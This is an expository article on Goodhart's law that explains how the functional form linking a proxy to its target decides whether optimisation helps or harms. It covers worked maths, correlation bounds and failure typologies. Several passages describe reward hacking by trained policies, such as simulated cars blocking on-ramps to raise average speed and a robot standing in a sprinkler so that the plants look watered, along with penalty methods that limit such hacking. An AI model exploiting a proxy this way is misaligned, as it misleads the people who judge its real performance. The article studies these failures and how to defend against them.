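# Goodhart failures that come from the functional form linking a proxy to its target

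## Proxies, targets and the shape of the link between them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide their decisions. Schools, hospitals, central banks and companies that train AI systems all face this problem because what they want (the target) is hard to measure, so they have to work with a number that stands in for it (the proxy).

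Take a school that wants its pupils to learn mathematics. Learning is the target, G. The school cannot observe it directly, so it sets a test, and the score is the proxy, M. To put both on one scale, let G be the percentage of all possible questions on the syllabus that a pupil could answer, and M the percentage that the pupil got right on the day. The difference between them is the error, ξ (the Greek letter xi):

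M = G + ξ

If a pupil who could answer 60% of the syllabus scores 68, the error is +8. It might come from lucky guesses, questions that happened to suit the pupil, or a month of practice in exam technique. The error in the equation is whatever part of the score is not learning, and it need not be random or harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the same equation and gives other cases, including citation counts as a proxy for good science. Optimisation pressure is how far someone goes to get a high M. A school applies little if it only glances at the scores once a year, and a lot if it ties teachers' pay to them.

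The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart was referring to central banks that tried to steer by the money supply. The remark appears in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" Strathern meant the number that people have to hit, which is M, not G.

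Both wordings describe a relationship breaking down, but neither specifies what happens to G. Suppose a university admits only applicants with marks above 95. Among the students it admits, marks will probably be a poor guide to who is better, so the correlation has more or less collapsed. The students may still be far better than the average applicant, and in that case the policy worked. The wordings also don't specify the relationship's original shape, or functional form, which is the rule by which the target depends on the proxy or on what people do to raise the proxy. A straight line, a curve that flattens, a curve that turns down and a line with a sudden step can all look like the same regularity if people have seen only a short stretch. Later work, notably *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), splits the law into several mechanisms, only some of which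 depend on shape.

### What a correlation measures

People usually justify a proxy by its correlation with the target. The correlation coefficient is

ρ = Cov(M, G) / √(Var(M) · Var(G))

The covariance in the numerator is positive when pupils with above-average scores tend to have above-average learning. Dividing it by the spread of each quantity puts the result between −1 and +1. A value of +1 means every pupil lies on one rising straight line. The square of ρ is the share of the variation in learning that the best-fitting straight line accounts for.

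El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that when the error is independent of the target, the formula reduces to ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the target. If pupils' learning has a standard deviation of 20 points and the error has a standard deviation of 10, then ε is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.89. That is a very good correlation by the standards of most social science, even though the standard deviation of the error is half that of the learning the school wants to measure.

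The coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, but the relationship may not be linear. If G equals M² and M is distributed symmetrically around zero, M determines G exactly, yet ρ is zero. In practice, it is more dangerous when ρ is close to 1 even though the relationship is curved, which can happen if the curve bends only slightly over the observed range. The coefficient is also an average over the cases in the data, so if no pupil has scored above 85, ρ is unaffected by how scores above 85 relate to learning.

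### Two curves that can differ

The conditional mean curve, h(m) = E[G | M = m], describes the link between proxy and target more fully than ρ does. To draw it, the school averages the learning of all pupils who scored 50, then of all who scored 51, and so on. The curve can be straight or bent, and it describes pupils as they are observed.

The response curve is the average value of the target when someone acts to set a variable to a given value. For the test score, this is E[G | set M = m]. It can differ from E[G | M = m], the average target when the score is merely observed to be m, even though the two look alike.

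Suppose 100 pupils take a test that has no error. Fifty did the homework all year, know 80% of the syllabus and score 80. The other fifty did not, know 40% and score 40. The correlation between score and knowledge is 1, and the conditional mean curve rises from 40 at a score of 40 to 80 at a score of 80. The head teacher now wants everyone at 80. One way to do this is to rewrite the marks, a case that Manheim and Garrabrant also use. Average learning would stay at 60 whether the head changed every mark to 80 or to 40, so the response curve for rewriting marks is flat.

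Another way is to get the remaining fifty pupils to do the homework. If it works for them as it did for the others, everyone scores 80 and knows 80% of the syllabus. The average score again rises by 20 points, but this time average learning also rises by 20 points. So each action has its own response curve, and the school cannot work it out from records of past scores without assuming something about what causes what. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, build on Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining, in which the conditional mean curve falls under seeing and the response curve under doing.

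### Selection and intervention

The curve that matters depends on how someone optimises. Selection means choosing existing cases with a high proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as a regulator picking a threshold c and keeping only the cases where M is at least c. A university that admits on marks selects in this way. It does not change the applicants, so the average learning of those it admits is the average of h(m) over the scores at or above the threshold.

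Intervention means changing the world so that the proxy rises, whether by giving extra lessons, coaching exam technique or altering the marks. The outcome then depends on the response curve, and the old relationship between proxy and target may not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose results are correlated across students. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which is one reason students do well on both, the remaining correlation comes from other factors and is likely to be lower.

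Abram Demski draws a related distinction in *Selection vs Control*. A search algorithm can try an option, see how good it is, and go back and try another, whereas a guided missile flies only one path and the alternatives remain hypothetical. Similarly, the university can check how earlier applicants with high marks turned out, but the head teacher sees only one outcome and has to assume something about what would have happened otherwise.

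Demski treats the distinction as loose rather than formal, and real cases mix the two. A university that publishes its cut-off has only selected, but next year's applicants may hire tutors to get over it, which is an intervention.

### How hard someone pushes

For selection, the fraction kept is a natural measure of pressure: keeping the top half is mild and keeping the top 1% is severe. KL divergence extends this idea to any change in a distribution. If p is the distribution of cases before optimisation and q the distribution after it, then

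KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over cases y drawn from q

The KL divergence is zero when q is the same as p and grows as q concentrates on cases that were rare under p. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that when someone keeps only a subset of the cases, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability. The divergence is therefore 0.69 nats for keeping the top half and 4.6 nats for keeping the top 1%.

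Much of the research on AI systems uses a slightly different form of selection called best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. For example, a language model writes n answers to a question, and a second model trained on human preferences, called a reward model, scores them. To see the arithmetic, suppose a fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A single toss gives heads half the time, while the better of two tosses gives heads three quarters of the time. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is ¾ · log(1.5) + ¼ · log(0.5), or about 0.13 nats.

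Researchers have commonly used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound and not always the true value. Its coin example shows how large the gap can get.

| n | Formula (nats) | Fair coin, true value (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
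| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

After ten tosses the best result is almost always heads, so further tosses change almost nothing. The true value cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when there are so many possible outcomes that n draws rarely produce the same one twice, which is often roughly true of long written answers.

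In best-of-n sampling, optimisation pressure grows slowly, with the logarithm of n. According to OpenAI, reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws. KL divergence also measures only how far a distribution has moved, not the direction, so two optimisation methods can reach the same number of nats and produce different values of the target.

### Light and heavy tails

Strong selection reaches cases that are rare in ordinary data, so it matters how rare extreme values are. The tail of a distribution, the part far from the centre, is heavy if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light if it falls at least as fast as one. The normal distribution (the bell curve) has a light tail, and a power law has a heavy one. The table gives the chance of exceeding x for a standard normal distribution, an exponential with probability e⁻ˣ, and a power law with probability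 1/x³.

| x | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 512 |

Each doubling of x divides the power-law probability by eight, no matter how large x already is. For the normal distribution, doubling x from 2 to 4 divides the probability by about 700, and doubling it again to 8 divides it by about 50 billion. At x = 2 the exponential and the power law give almost the same probability, so a modest sample of ordinary cases might not be enough to tell them apart.

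The distributions also differ in how quickly probability falls beyond an extreme value. Given that a quantity has already passed 10, the chance that it has also passed 11 is about 1 in 40,000 for the normal distribution, 37% for the exponential and 75% for the power law. A heavy-tailed error could therefore plausibly explain an extremely high proxy value, while a normal error of the same typical size hardly could. A proxy with a ceiling, such as a mark out of 100, has essentially no tail, but citation counts, profits and a reward model's scores may have no ceiling.

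### The question

People usually pick a proxy because it tracks the target in the cases they know. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a quantity that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that some ordinary "base policy" produces. In one of the paper's experiments, a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers on a simulated road network. The target is short total commute time and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Trained on speed alone, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the main road flowed freely, but the cars queued behind them on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,400. Training on the same proxy with a penalty for straying far from ordinary driving raised the true reward to about −1,150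 at the best setting.

Both runs had the same proxy and the same initial correlation between the proxy and the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a positive correlation in a reference set of cases does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, but that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful under pressure. If a proxy and its target are correlated now, what determines whether pushing the proxy further will help the target, stop helping it or harm it?

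## Why correlation does not settle what optimisation will do

Two targets can have the same correlation with a proxy but respond in opposite ways when someone optimises the proxy. Suppose an employer gives every applicant the same test and uses the score to fill two kinds of job. Let Z, the score in standard deviations above the average, follow a standard normal distribution, and let G be performance in the job.

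Target one: G = 0.6Z + noise with variance 0.64

Target two: G = 0.6Z − 0.2(Z² − 1) + noise with variance 0.56

The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and does not depend on the score. In the first job, average performance rises by 0.6 for each extra standard deviation of test score. In the second job, people with very high scores get bored, so average performance levels off and starts to fall at Z = 1.5.

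Both targets have a variance of 1 and a correlation of exactly 0.6 with the test. The extra term in the second target does not affect the correlation, because it is the same at scores of +2 and −2. Testing a million applicants would only confirm the 0.6 more precisely. About 93% of applicants score below 1.5, where performance still rises with the score in both jobs.

Now the employer favours high scorers by making each applicant's chance of being hired proportional to e^(sZ). With s = 1, an applicant is 2.7 times as likely to get the job as someone one standard deviation lower. This moves the average score of the people hired from 0 to s and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the original pool is s²/2, and the average of Z² − 1 rises from 0 to s². Target one therefore gains 0.6s, and target two gains 0.6s − 0.2s².

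| s | KL (nats) | Gain in target one | Gain in target two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.40 | −0.80 |

At s = 0.5 the employer could hardly tell the two jobs apart. The gain in target two peaks at s = 1.5, and beyond s = 3 the employer would do better to hire at random. The decline comes from selecting applicants in a region where one curve bends, not from cheating on the test or any change in the applicants.

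The result also depends on the method of selection, even when the correlation and the KL divergence are both fixed. If the employer hires everyone above a cut-off c, target two gains (0.6 − 0.2c) times the average score of those hired, so it falls below its starting value only when c exceeds 3, a score that about 1 applicant in 740 reaches. A cut-off that keeps the top 1.1% gives a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, the same as reweighting with s = 3, but target two still gains 0.37 under the cut-off and nothing under reweighting. This is because most of the people above that cut-off score between 2.3 and 3, whereas reweighting puts half of those hired above 3.

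### The first two terms of the gain curve

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive the general effect of gentle exponential reweighting. They chose exponential reweighting because it achieves the highest average proxy value for a given KL divergence. It is also the ideal solution to maximising a proxy minus a KL penalty, as developers often do when training language models on human preferences.

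Let d be the KL divergence, Z the proxy in standard deviations from its mean, and g the target minus its average. Then for small d,

gain in the target ≈ A√d + Bd

A = √2 · E[gZ]

B = E[gZ²] − ⅔ · E[gZ] · E[Z³]

with all averages taken over the original cases and an error that shrinks like d^(3/2).

The correlation enters through A, because E[gZ] is the correlation multiplied by the target's standard deviation. The square root appears because, near the start, the gain is proportional to the strength of the reweighting while the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that strength, so the first hundredth of a nat produces much more gain than the next.

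B measures how the curve bends at the start. Its first term, E[gZ²], is negative when cases far from the average proxy value have below-average targets. This includes both ends of the proxy scale, so unusually bad cases at the bottom also make the term negative, even though optimisation moves away from them. The second term corrects for skewness. If the proxy has a long upper tail, a given amount of reweighting requires more KL, so a fixed d allows less reweighting and the gain is smaller.

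In the hiring example, A is 0.85 for both targets, while B is 0 for target one and −0.4 for target two. Substituting d = s²/2 into the formula recovers 0.6s and 0.6s − 0.2s² exactly, but the exact match is peculiar to this example. A third job could have the same formula as target two plus 0.05(Z³ − 3Z), with a noise variance of 0.545 to keep the total at 1. Its correlation with the test would again be 0.6, and A and B would be the same as for target two, but its gain would be 0.6s − 0.2s² + 0.05s³, which never stops rising. The extra moments in B describe the curve a little further out than correlation does, but they don't determine its shape beyond that.

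What holds at every strength of reweighting is an identity that Choi and colleagues prove for the slope:

slope of the gain with respect to d = (1/s) · Cov(h(Z), Z) / Var(Z)

Here h is the conditional mean curve, and the covariance and variance are those of the reweighted cases, not the original ones. The ratio Cov/Var is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through h in the region that optimisation has reached. The target improves as long as that slope is positive. In the second job the slope is 0.6 − 0.4s, which reaches zero at s = 1.5. The correlation in the original data determines the slope only at s = 0.

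The identity requires that reweighting by the proxy changes the number of cases at each proxy value but not the mix of cases there. This is true when selecting among existing cases, but it can fail when people act to raise their scores.

### How well the two terms predict

Choi and colleagues tested their method, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), on collections of texts that several people had rated. In most tests, the proxy was one rater's scores and the target was the average of the other raters' scores. In another, the proxy was the score given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts, predicted the gain from reweighting the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits for each pair of proxy and target. The table gives the average gain at d = 0.10 and the average size of the prediction error. Units differ between datasets, so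 only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Texts | Proxy | Actual gain | Error using A only | Error using A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries (SummEval) | One human rater | 0.2147 | 0.0310 | 0.0174 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | GPT-4o | 0.0680 | 0.0165 | 0.0118 |
| Translations (WMT) | One human rater | 0.8524 | 0.1298 | 0.0846 |
| Stories (OpenMEVA) | One human rater | 0.3327 | 0.0162 | 0.0148 |

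Adding B cut the error by 8% to 44%. A third forecast, based on how consistent the ratings were rather than on how the proxy related to the target, did far worse. For GPT-4o, its average error was 0.15, more than twice the gain it was meant to predict.

The direction of the bend differed between datasets. In a separate check of the formula, B was negative for all 32 pairs of proxy and target in SummEval and all 61 in one set of translation ratings, but for only 2 of the 15 in the story ratings. The direction can also differ between two proxies for the same target. For the coherence of 1,600 summaries, B was −0.073 with GPT-4o as the proxy and +0.020 with ROUGE-1, a score based on the words a summary shares with a reference text.

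This is good evidence for the formula, but only over a very short range. At d = 0.10, the hiring example is only at s = 0.45, where the bend reduces the gain by about 15%. In the experiments, B typically made up between 1% and 13% of the forecast. Including it lowered the average error on 56% to 67% of the splits, so it helped on average but not reliably. Fitting a flexible curve to the ratings worked about as well. Estimates of B are also sensitive to extreme values. When Choi and colleagues replaced 1% of the proxy scores in the story data with extreme values, the new estimates had almost no relation to the old ones.

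They say the method applies only to gentle optimisation, and they make no forecast beyond d = 0.10. Even taking the better of two samples, at up to 0.19 nats, usually exceeds that limit. Only 4 of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined fell within it. A negative B means the gain is starting to level off, and they warn against reading it as a prediction that the target will eventually fall. Most of the tests reweighted existing texts without training a model. When they trained a small language model, with a second reward model standing in for human judgement, the target rose about half as much as it would have under ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence.

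### When correlation is enough, and when it is unnecessary

If the proxy and the target are jointly normal, the correlation fixes the entire curve. Joint normality means that every weighted sum of the two has a normal distribution, and it forces the conditional mean curve to be a straight line. Under exponential reweighting the gain is then

correlation × standard deviation of the target × √(2d)

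for every d, however large. Target one is an example. With a positive correlation, more selection always helps, and a weak correlation only makes the improvement slower.

Anyone who uses a correlation to predict what optimisation will do is in effect assuming something like this. The assumption is stronger than it looks, because it concerns the two variables together. In the second job the test scores are perfectly normal and performance is only mildly skewed (skewness −0.5), so separate histograms would not look alarming. If h is a straight line everywhere, the target's average gain is proportional to the proxy's gain under any method of selection, whether or not anything is normal. Heavy-tailed errors are one reason h may not stay straight.

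A proxy can also be safe to optimise even if all its values are wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the target plus a constant. It ranks candidates exactly as the target does, so best-of-n picks the best one, and drawing more candidates cannot lower the expected target value.

In that case the correlation is still perfect, but the same reasoning applies to any proxy that always rises with the target, even if the correlation is poor. Suppose G is standard normal and the proxy is e^(2G). The correlation is only 0.27, because a few enormous proxy values dominate the calculation. Yet the highest proxy value always belongs to the highest G. An employer who compared correlations would choose the test in the second job, with its correlation of 0.6, over this proxy, and would get worse results under strong selection.

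This protection applies only to picking individual cases by rank. When someone compares averages of the proxy, the size of the errors matters again. Suppose the proxy is e^(2G), and the choice is between a sure G of 1 and a coin toss between G = 2 and G = −3. The coin toss has the higher average proxy (27.3 against 7.4) but the lower average G (−0.5 against 1). A system that learns by maximising its average reward makes this kind of comparison, so a proxy that ranks individual outcomes perfectly can still be a bad reward for it. Adding a constant to the proxy is still harmless because it shifts every average equally.

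### What a correlation can guarantee

The best defence of correlation is that it guarantees an improvement if optimisation stays close enough to the cases in which the correlation was measured. Laidlaw and colleagues built on this idea when they defined reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy had. The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, because nobody would call their bad results hacking. The base policy is a natural threshold for harm, since a designer whose optimised system does worse could have kept the old one. An earlier definition of an unhackable proxy turned out to require a rescaled copy of the true reward, which hardly any real proxy is.

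Their guarantee measures distance by chi-squared divergence instead of KL. With p and q again standing for the distributions before and after optimisation,

χ² = the average of q(y)/p(y) − 1 over cases y drawn from q

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A case that has become 1,000 times as common contributes 999 to the chi-squared average and 6.9 to the KL average, so chi-squared increases far more when optimisation makes rare cases common. For a policy that acts over time, each "case" is a combination of a situation and an action, and the distribution is how often the policy encounters each combination.

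With a correlation of r between proxy and target under the base policy, the theorem is

gain in target ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the standardised target and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the distribution can move the average of any quantity by at most its original standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the rise in the proxy, and the rest must come from the target. Nothing in this argument requires a straight line or a normal distribution.

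Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further and worked out the worst result among all targets that have the given correlation with the proxy:

worst gain in target = r · (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

Both formulas are easy to apply to the hiring example, where r is 0.6, the proxy's gain is s, and χ² is e^(s²) − 1.

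| s | KL (nats) | Guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case of Liu and colleagues | Actual gain in target two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | −1.38 | −1.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | −6.43 | −4.43 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −115 | −70 | 0 |

The two formulas always reach zero at the same point, here s = 0.91. Up to that point, a correlation of 0.6 guarantees an improvement whatever the shape of the relationship. Beyond it, some target with the same correlation would end up worse than before. A higher correlation extends the guarantee only modestly, to 1.4 nats if r is 0.9 and 2.8 nats if r is 0.99.

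For best-of-n with a normally distributed proxy, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The same calculation shows that a correlation of 0.6 guarantees an improvement up to the best of 7. With the best of 8, a random draw would do better on average for some target with that correlation.

These worst cases are extreme. The target that does worst under exponential reweighting falls exponentially at high scores, which few real targets are likely to do. Liu and colleagues accept that a worst case over every possible target can be implausible and make a policy too cautious. Getting a stronger guarantee from the same correlation requires an assumption about the functional form, and their second method assumes that the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic task.

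### The guarantee in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea by training policies with a penalty on √χ² in the traffic simulation and four other tasks. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In a simulation of diabetes care, it prioritised the cost of insulin over the patient's health. For chatbot answers, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one the target. In a toy world with a robot that waters tomatoes, the proxy also rewarded standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. The figures are true rewards, and higher is better.

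| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Proxy with KL penalty on actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −12.20 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −73.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.81 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 6.33 |

In every task, the proxy correlated with the target under the base policy, yet optimising the proxy alone did harm. With the χ² penalty, the optimised policy beat the base policy each time. The KL penalty in the last column, a kind that developers commonly use for language models, compares only the actions that two policies take in the same situation. That was not enough in the diabetes task, where giving slightly less insulin at each step changed each action only a little but, over many steps, took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and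 colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general.

The results probably overstate somewhat how well the method would work in practice. The table reports the best penalty strength for each task, and finding it required knowing the true reward, which a designer would not have. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but it depends on r, and measuring r also requires some access to the target. A method can also avoid harm without performing well. For comparison, a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65 in the pandemic task.

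The guarantee also does not cover situations that the base policy never encounters. Correlation measured under that policy does not constrain the target there, and Liu and colleagues point out that the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad. They found that policies trained with the original method still entered such situations, because the network that estimates how far a policy has strayed from the base policy had received too little training. Training that network more reduced the problem. Even where the theorem applies, it can be useless. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the target, but the guaranteed gain is not above zero for any policy.

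Staying close to the starting point is therefore safe, but it sometimes means giving up a real gain. At s = 3 the worst-case gain is −70 for both jobs, because the formula uses only the correlation, the proxy's gain and the distance, which are the same for both. The actual gains are 1.8 and 0. Wahi makes a similar point about distance: a large move can be harmless if the proxy stays accurate in that direction, while a small move can do damage if there is a flaw near the starting point.

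For some tasks, no high-performing reference policy exists, and a system that stays close to a poor one will also perform poorly. For these tasks, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, let the system move away from the reference policy and use human preferences to correct the proxy where it turns out to be wrong.

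## Classifying the failures by cause and by outcome

The right way to correct a proxy depends on why it failed. A school whose scores have risen without any gain in learning may have misunderstood what causes what, misjudged how much an extra lesson helps, or mistaken a run of lucky results for progress. Some researchers classify failures by these causes and others by how bad the outcome is for the target, and the two classifications are easy to confuse.

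### Structure, function and randomness

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), describes a typology that Justin Shovelain developed at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on the risks of AI. It starts from a causal diagram with three variables:

I → G → M

I is the intervention, something a person can set directly, such as hours of lessons. It affects the target G, which affects the measure M. Each variable also has a noise term U, so G = f(I, U). By definition, nothing else in the diagram affects the noise terms.

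A structural error is a mistake about which variables matter or which arrows exist. For example, researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but if the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help the patient. A functional error is a mistake about f, the shape of the dependence. An error of randomness is a mistake about the distribution of U, as when planners assume that accident severities have a light tail and prepare too little for the worst accidents.

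Mateusz counts a result as a Goodhart failure only if the target falls short of expectations and the person, on learning this, sees that a different intervention would have been better. A school that expected lessons to add 10 points of learning and got 5 has not failed in this sense if lessons were still its best option. Manheim and Garrabrant's criterion is instead that the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapses, so the two schemes don't cover exactly the same cases.

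The typology also classifies failures by how the mistake arose. In a learning failure, the person's model was already wrong when they learned it. In a transfer failure, the model was right at first, but the world changed before they acted. In a non-interference failure, the model would have stayed right if they had not acted. Crossing these three causes with structure, function and randomness gives nine kinds of failure. Mateusz gives examples of functional errors without dividing them by cause, but examples for each cause are easy to find.

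A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows a learning failure. An algorithm recommends items to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The designer has the right formula for this drift but one wrong number in it, believing that it takes 50 recommendations to count as much as the user's original taste, when it takes only 5. Across randomly drawn settings of the algorithm, predicted and actual satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. But out of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest predicted satisfaction (61,099) has an actual satisfaction of 986, while the highest actual satisfaction of any setting is 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real recommenders.

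As an example of a transfer failure, suppose a farm learns over ten wet years that yield rises with fertiliser up to 200 kg per hectare. The climate then turns dry, and anything above 120 kg damages the crop. The farm's curve was right for the old climate, and the farm did not cause the change.

Manheim and Garrabrant give an example of non-interference in which a planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one area slow the wind. They say this kind of failure requires no misunderstanding of the original relationship. Mateusz still treats it as a misunderstanding because, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by acting on its variables.

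Whether an error is structural or functional depends on what the diagram includes. If the farm had put rainfall in its diagram, it could have learned one function that held in both climates, so its mistake was also structural. Mateusz lists the old belief that a little alcohol improves health as a functional error. The evidence was a U-shaped curve in which light drinkers did better than people who drank nothing. But many of the non-drinkers had a history of alcohol abuse, and the first part of the curve flattened once researchers accounted for this. The curve was wrong because a variable was missing, so this looks more like a structural error.

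### A test for functional error

Mateusz's test is whether an order of preference over interventions carries through to the target. Let V(i) be the average target when someone sets I to i, and let V̂(i) be what they believe it to be. The learned function passes if

V̂(i) > V̂(j) implies V(i) ≥ V(j)

for every pair of options that they might actually choose between. It need not hold for options that nobody will consider.

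The hiring example shows why that restriction matters, because whether the employer's belief leads to a correct ranking depends on who applies. Suppose the employer believes that average performance in the second job is 0.6 times the test score, but it is actually 0.6z − 0.2(z² − 1) at a score of z. If no applicant scores above 1.5, the employer ranks them all correctly. If one applicant scores 3, the employer ranks that person first, but expected performance at that score is only 0.2, compared with 0.6 for an applicant who scores 1.

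By this test, another of Mateusz's examples is often not an error. Biologists once expected an animal's resting metabolic rate to grow with the ⅔ power of its mass, until Max Kleiber found in the 1930s that the ¾ power fitted better. For an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another, the old rule predicts a rate about 460 times as high and Kleiber's predicts 1,000 times. Both rules rank animals in the same order. The difference would matter to a zoo deciding how much food to buy, because the zoo is choosing an amount and would buy too little for its elephants if it used the old rule.

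A target that levels off also passes, since pushing the proxy further does no harm. But if pushing uses resources, the person wants the target minus the value of those resources, and that quantity starts to fall where the target flattens.

Mistakes about randomness can be harmless for a similar reason. If G = f(I) + U and only the average of G matters, a wrong distribution for U shifts the forecast for every option by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. But if G = I × U, and U averages −0.1 when the person thinks it averages +0.5, the person will choose the option with the highest I when the one with the lowest I is best.

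### Garrabrant's four types

In 2017, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed an older and better-known classification with four types:

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise.
- Extremal: where the proxy is extreme, the world differs from the ordinary cases in which people observed the relationship.
- Causal: the proxy and the target are correlated, but acting on the proxy does not move the target in the way the correlation suggests.
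- Adversarial: other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant later divided the extremal type in two. In one, model insufficiency, a learned approximation is accurate in the observed region, but selection moves to a region where it isn't. They give the example of fitting a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data. If G = M − 0.01M³, the cubic term changes G by at most 0.01 while M stays between −1 and 1. At M = 10, it cancels the linear term and G is 0.

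In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions:

G = M + x when M ≤ a

G = M + y when M > a

An instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit creates a break like this. So does the top of the atmospheric boundary layer, because wind speed depends on height differently above it.

With enough precise data from the ordinary range, someone could in principle detect the cubic term and predict the downturn, but no amount of data from below *a* reveals the value of *y*. Both cases can be learning failures in Shovelain's typology, because the cubic term and the break may have been there all along.

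### Where the two schemes disagree

Mateusz assigns each of Garrabrant's types a place in the newer typology, but none of the four fits exactly.

| Garrabrant's type | Place in Shovelain's typology | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | A direct path from I to M | The original type needs only noise, with no such path |
| Extremal | A special case of functional error | An ignored cause or a wrong noise distribution can also produce it |
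| Causal | Structural error | Manheim and Garrabrant include actions that alter a relationship people had understood |
| Adversarial | A change in the environment between learning and acting | Other agents can cause any of the other three types |

The regressional type fits worst. Take the earlier school example, with standard deviations of 20 points for learning and 10 for the error. If both are normal and independent, pupils who score 30 points above the mean are, on average, 24 points above it in learning, and the other 6 points are luck. If the school selects these pupils and tests them again, their average score falls to 24 points above the mean. If the school instead coaches every pupil in exam technique and adds 6 points to each score without any learning, there is a direct path from the intervention to the measure, and the 6 points remain at the next test.

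Mateusz justifies the mapping by arguing that nothing can affect a noise term, so the "noise" that optimisation raises must be something else. This is right for interventions, but selection raises the average error by picking people who were lucky, without changing anyone's error. Mateusz also gives regression to the mean as an example under randomness, which is the more natural place for plain noise.

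Whether plain noise counts as a Goodhart failure is debatable. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an essay replying to Garrabrant, argues that if basketball players' average ability keeps rising with height, height is still a good measure even though the tallest player isn't the best. The essay would reserve the term for losses beyond those that any imperfect correlation causes. Mateusz's definition supports this view, since someone picking players by height alone would do nothing differently after learning about the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, call the regressional type the most fundamental because no inexact measure can avoid it.

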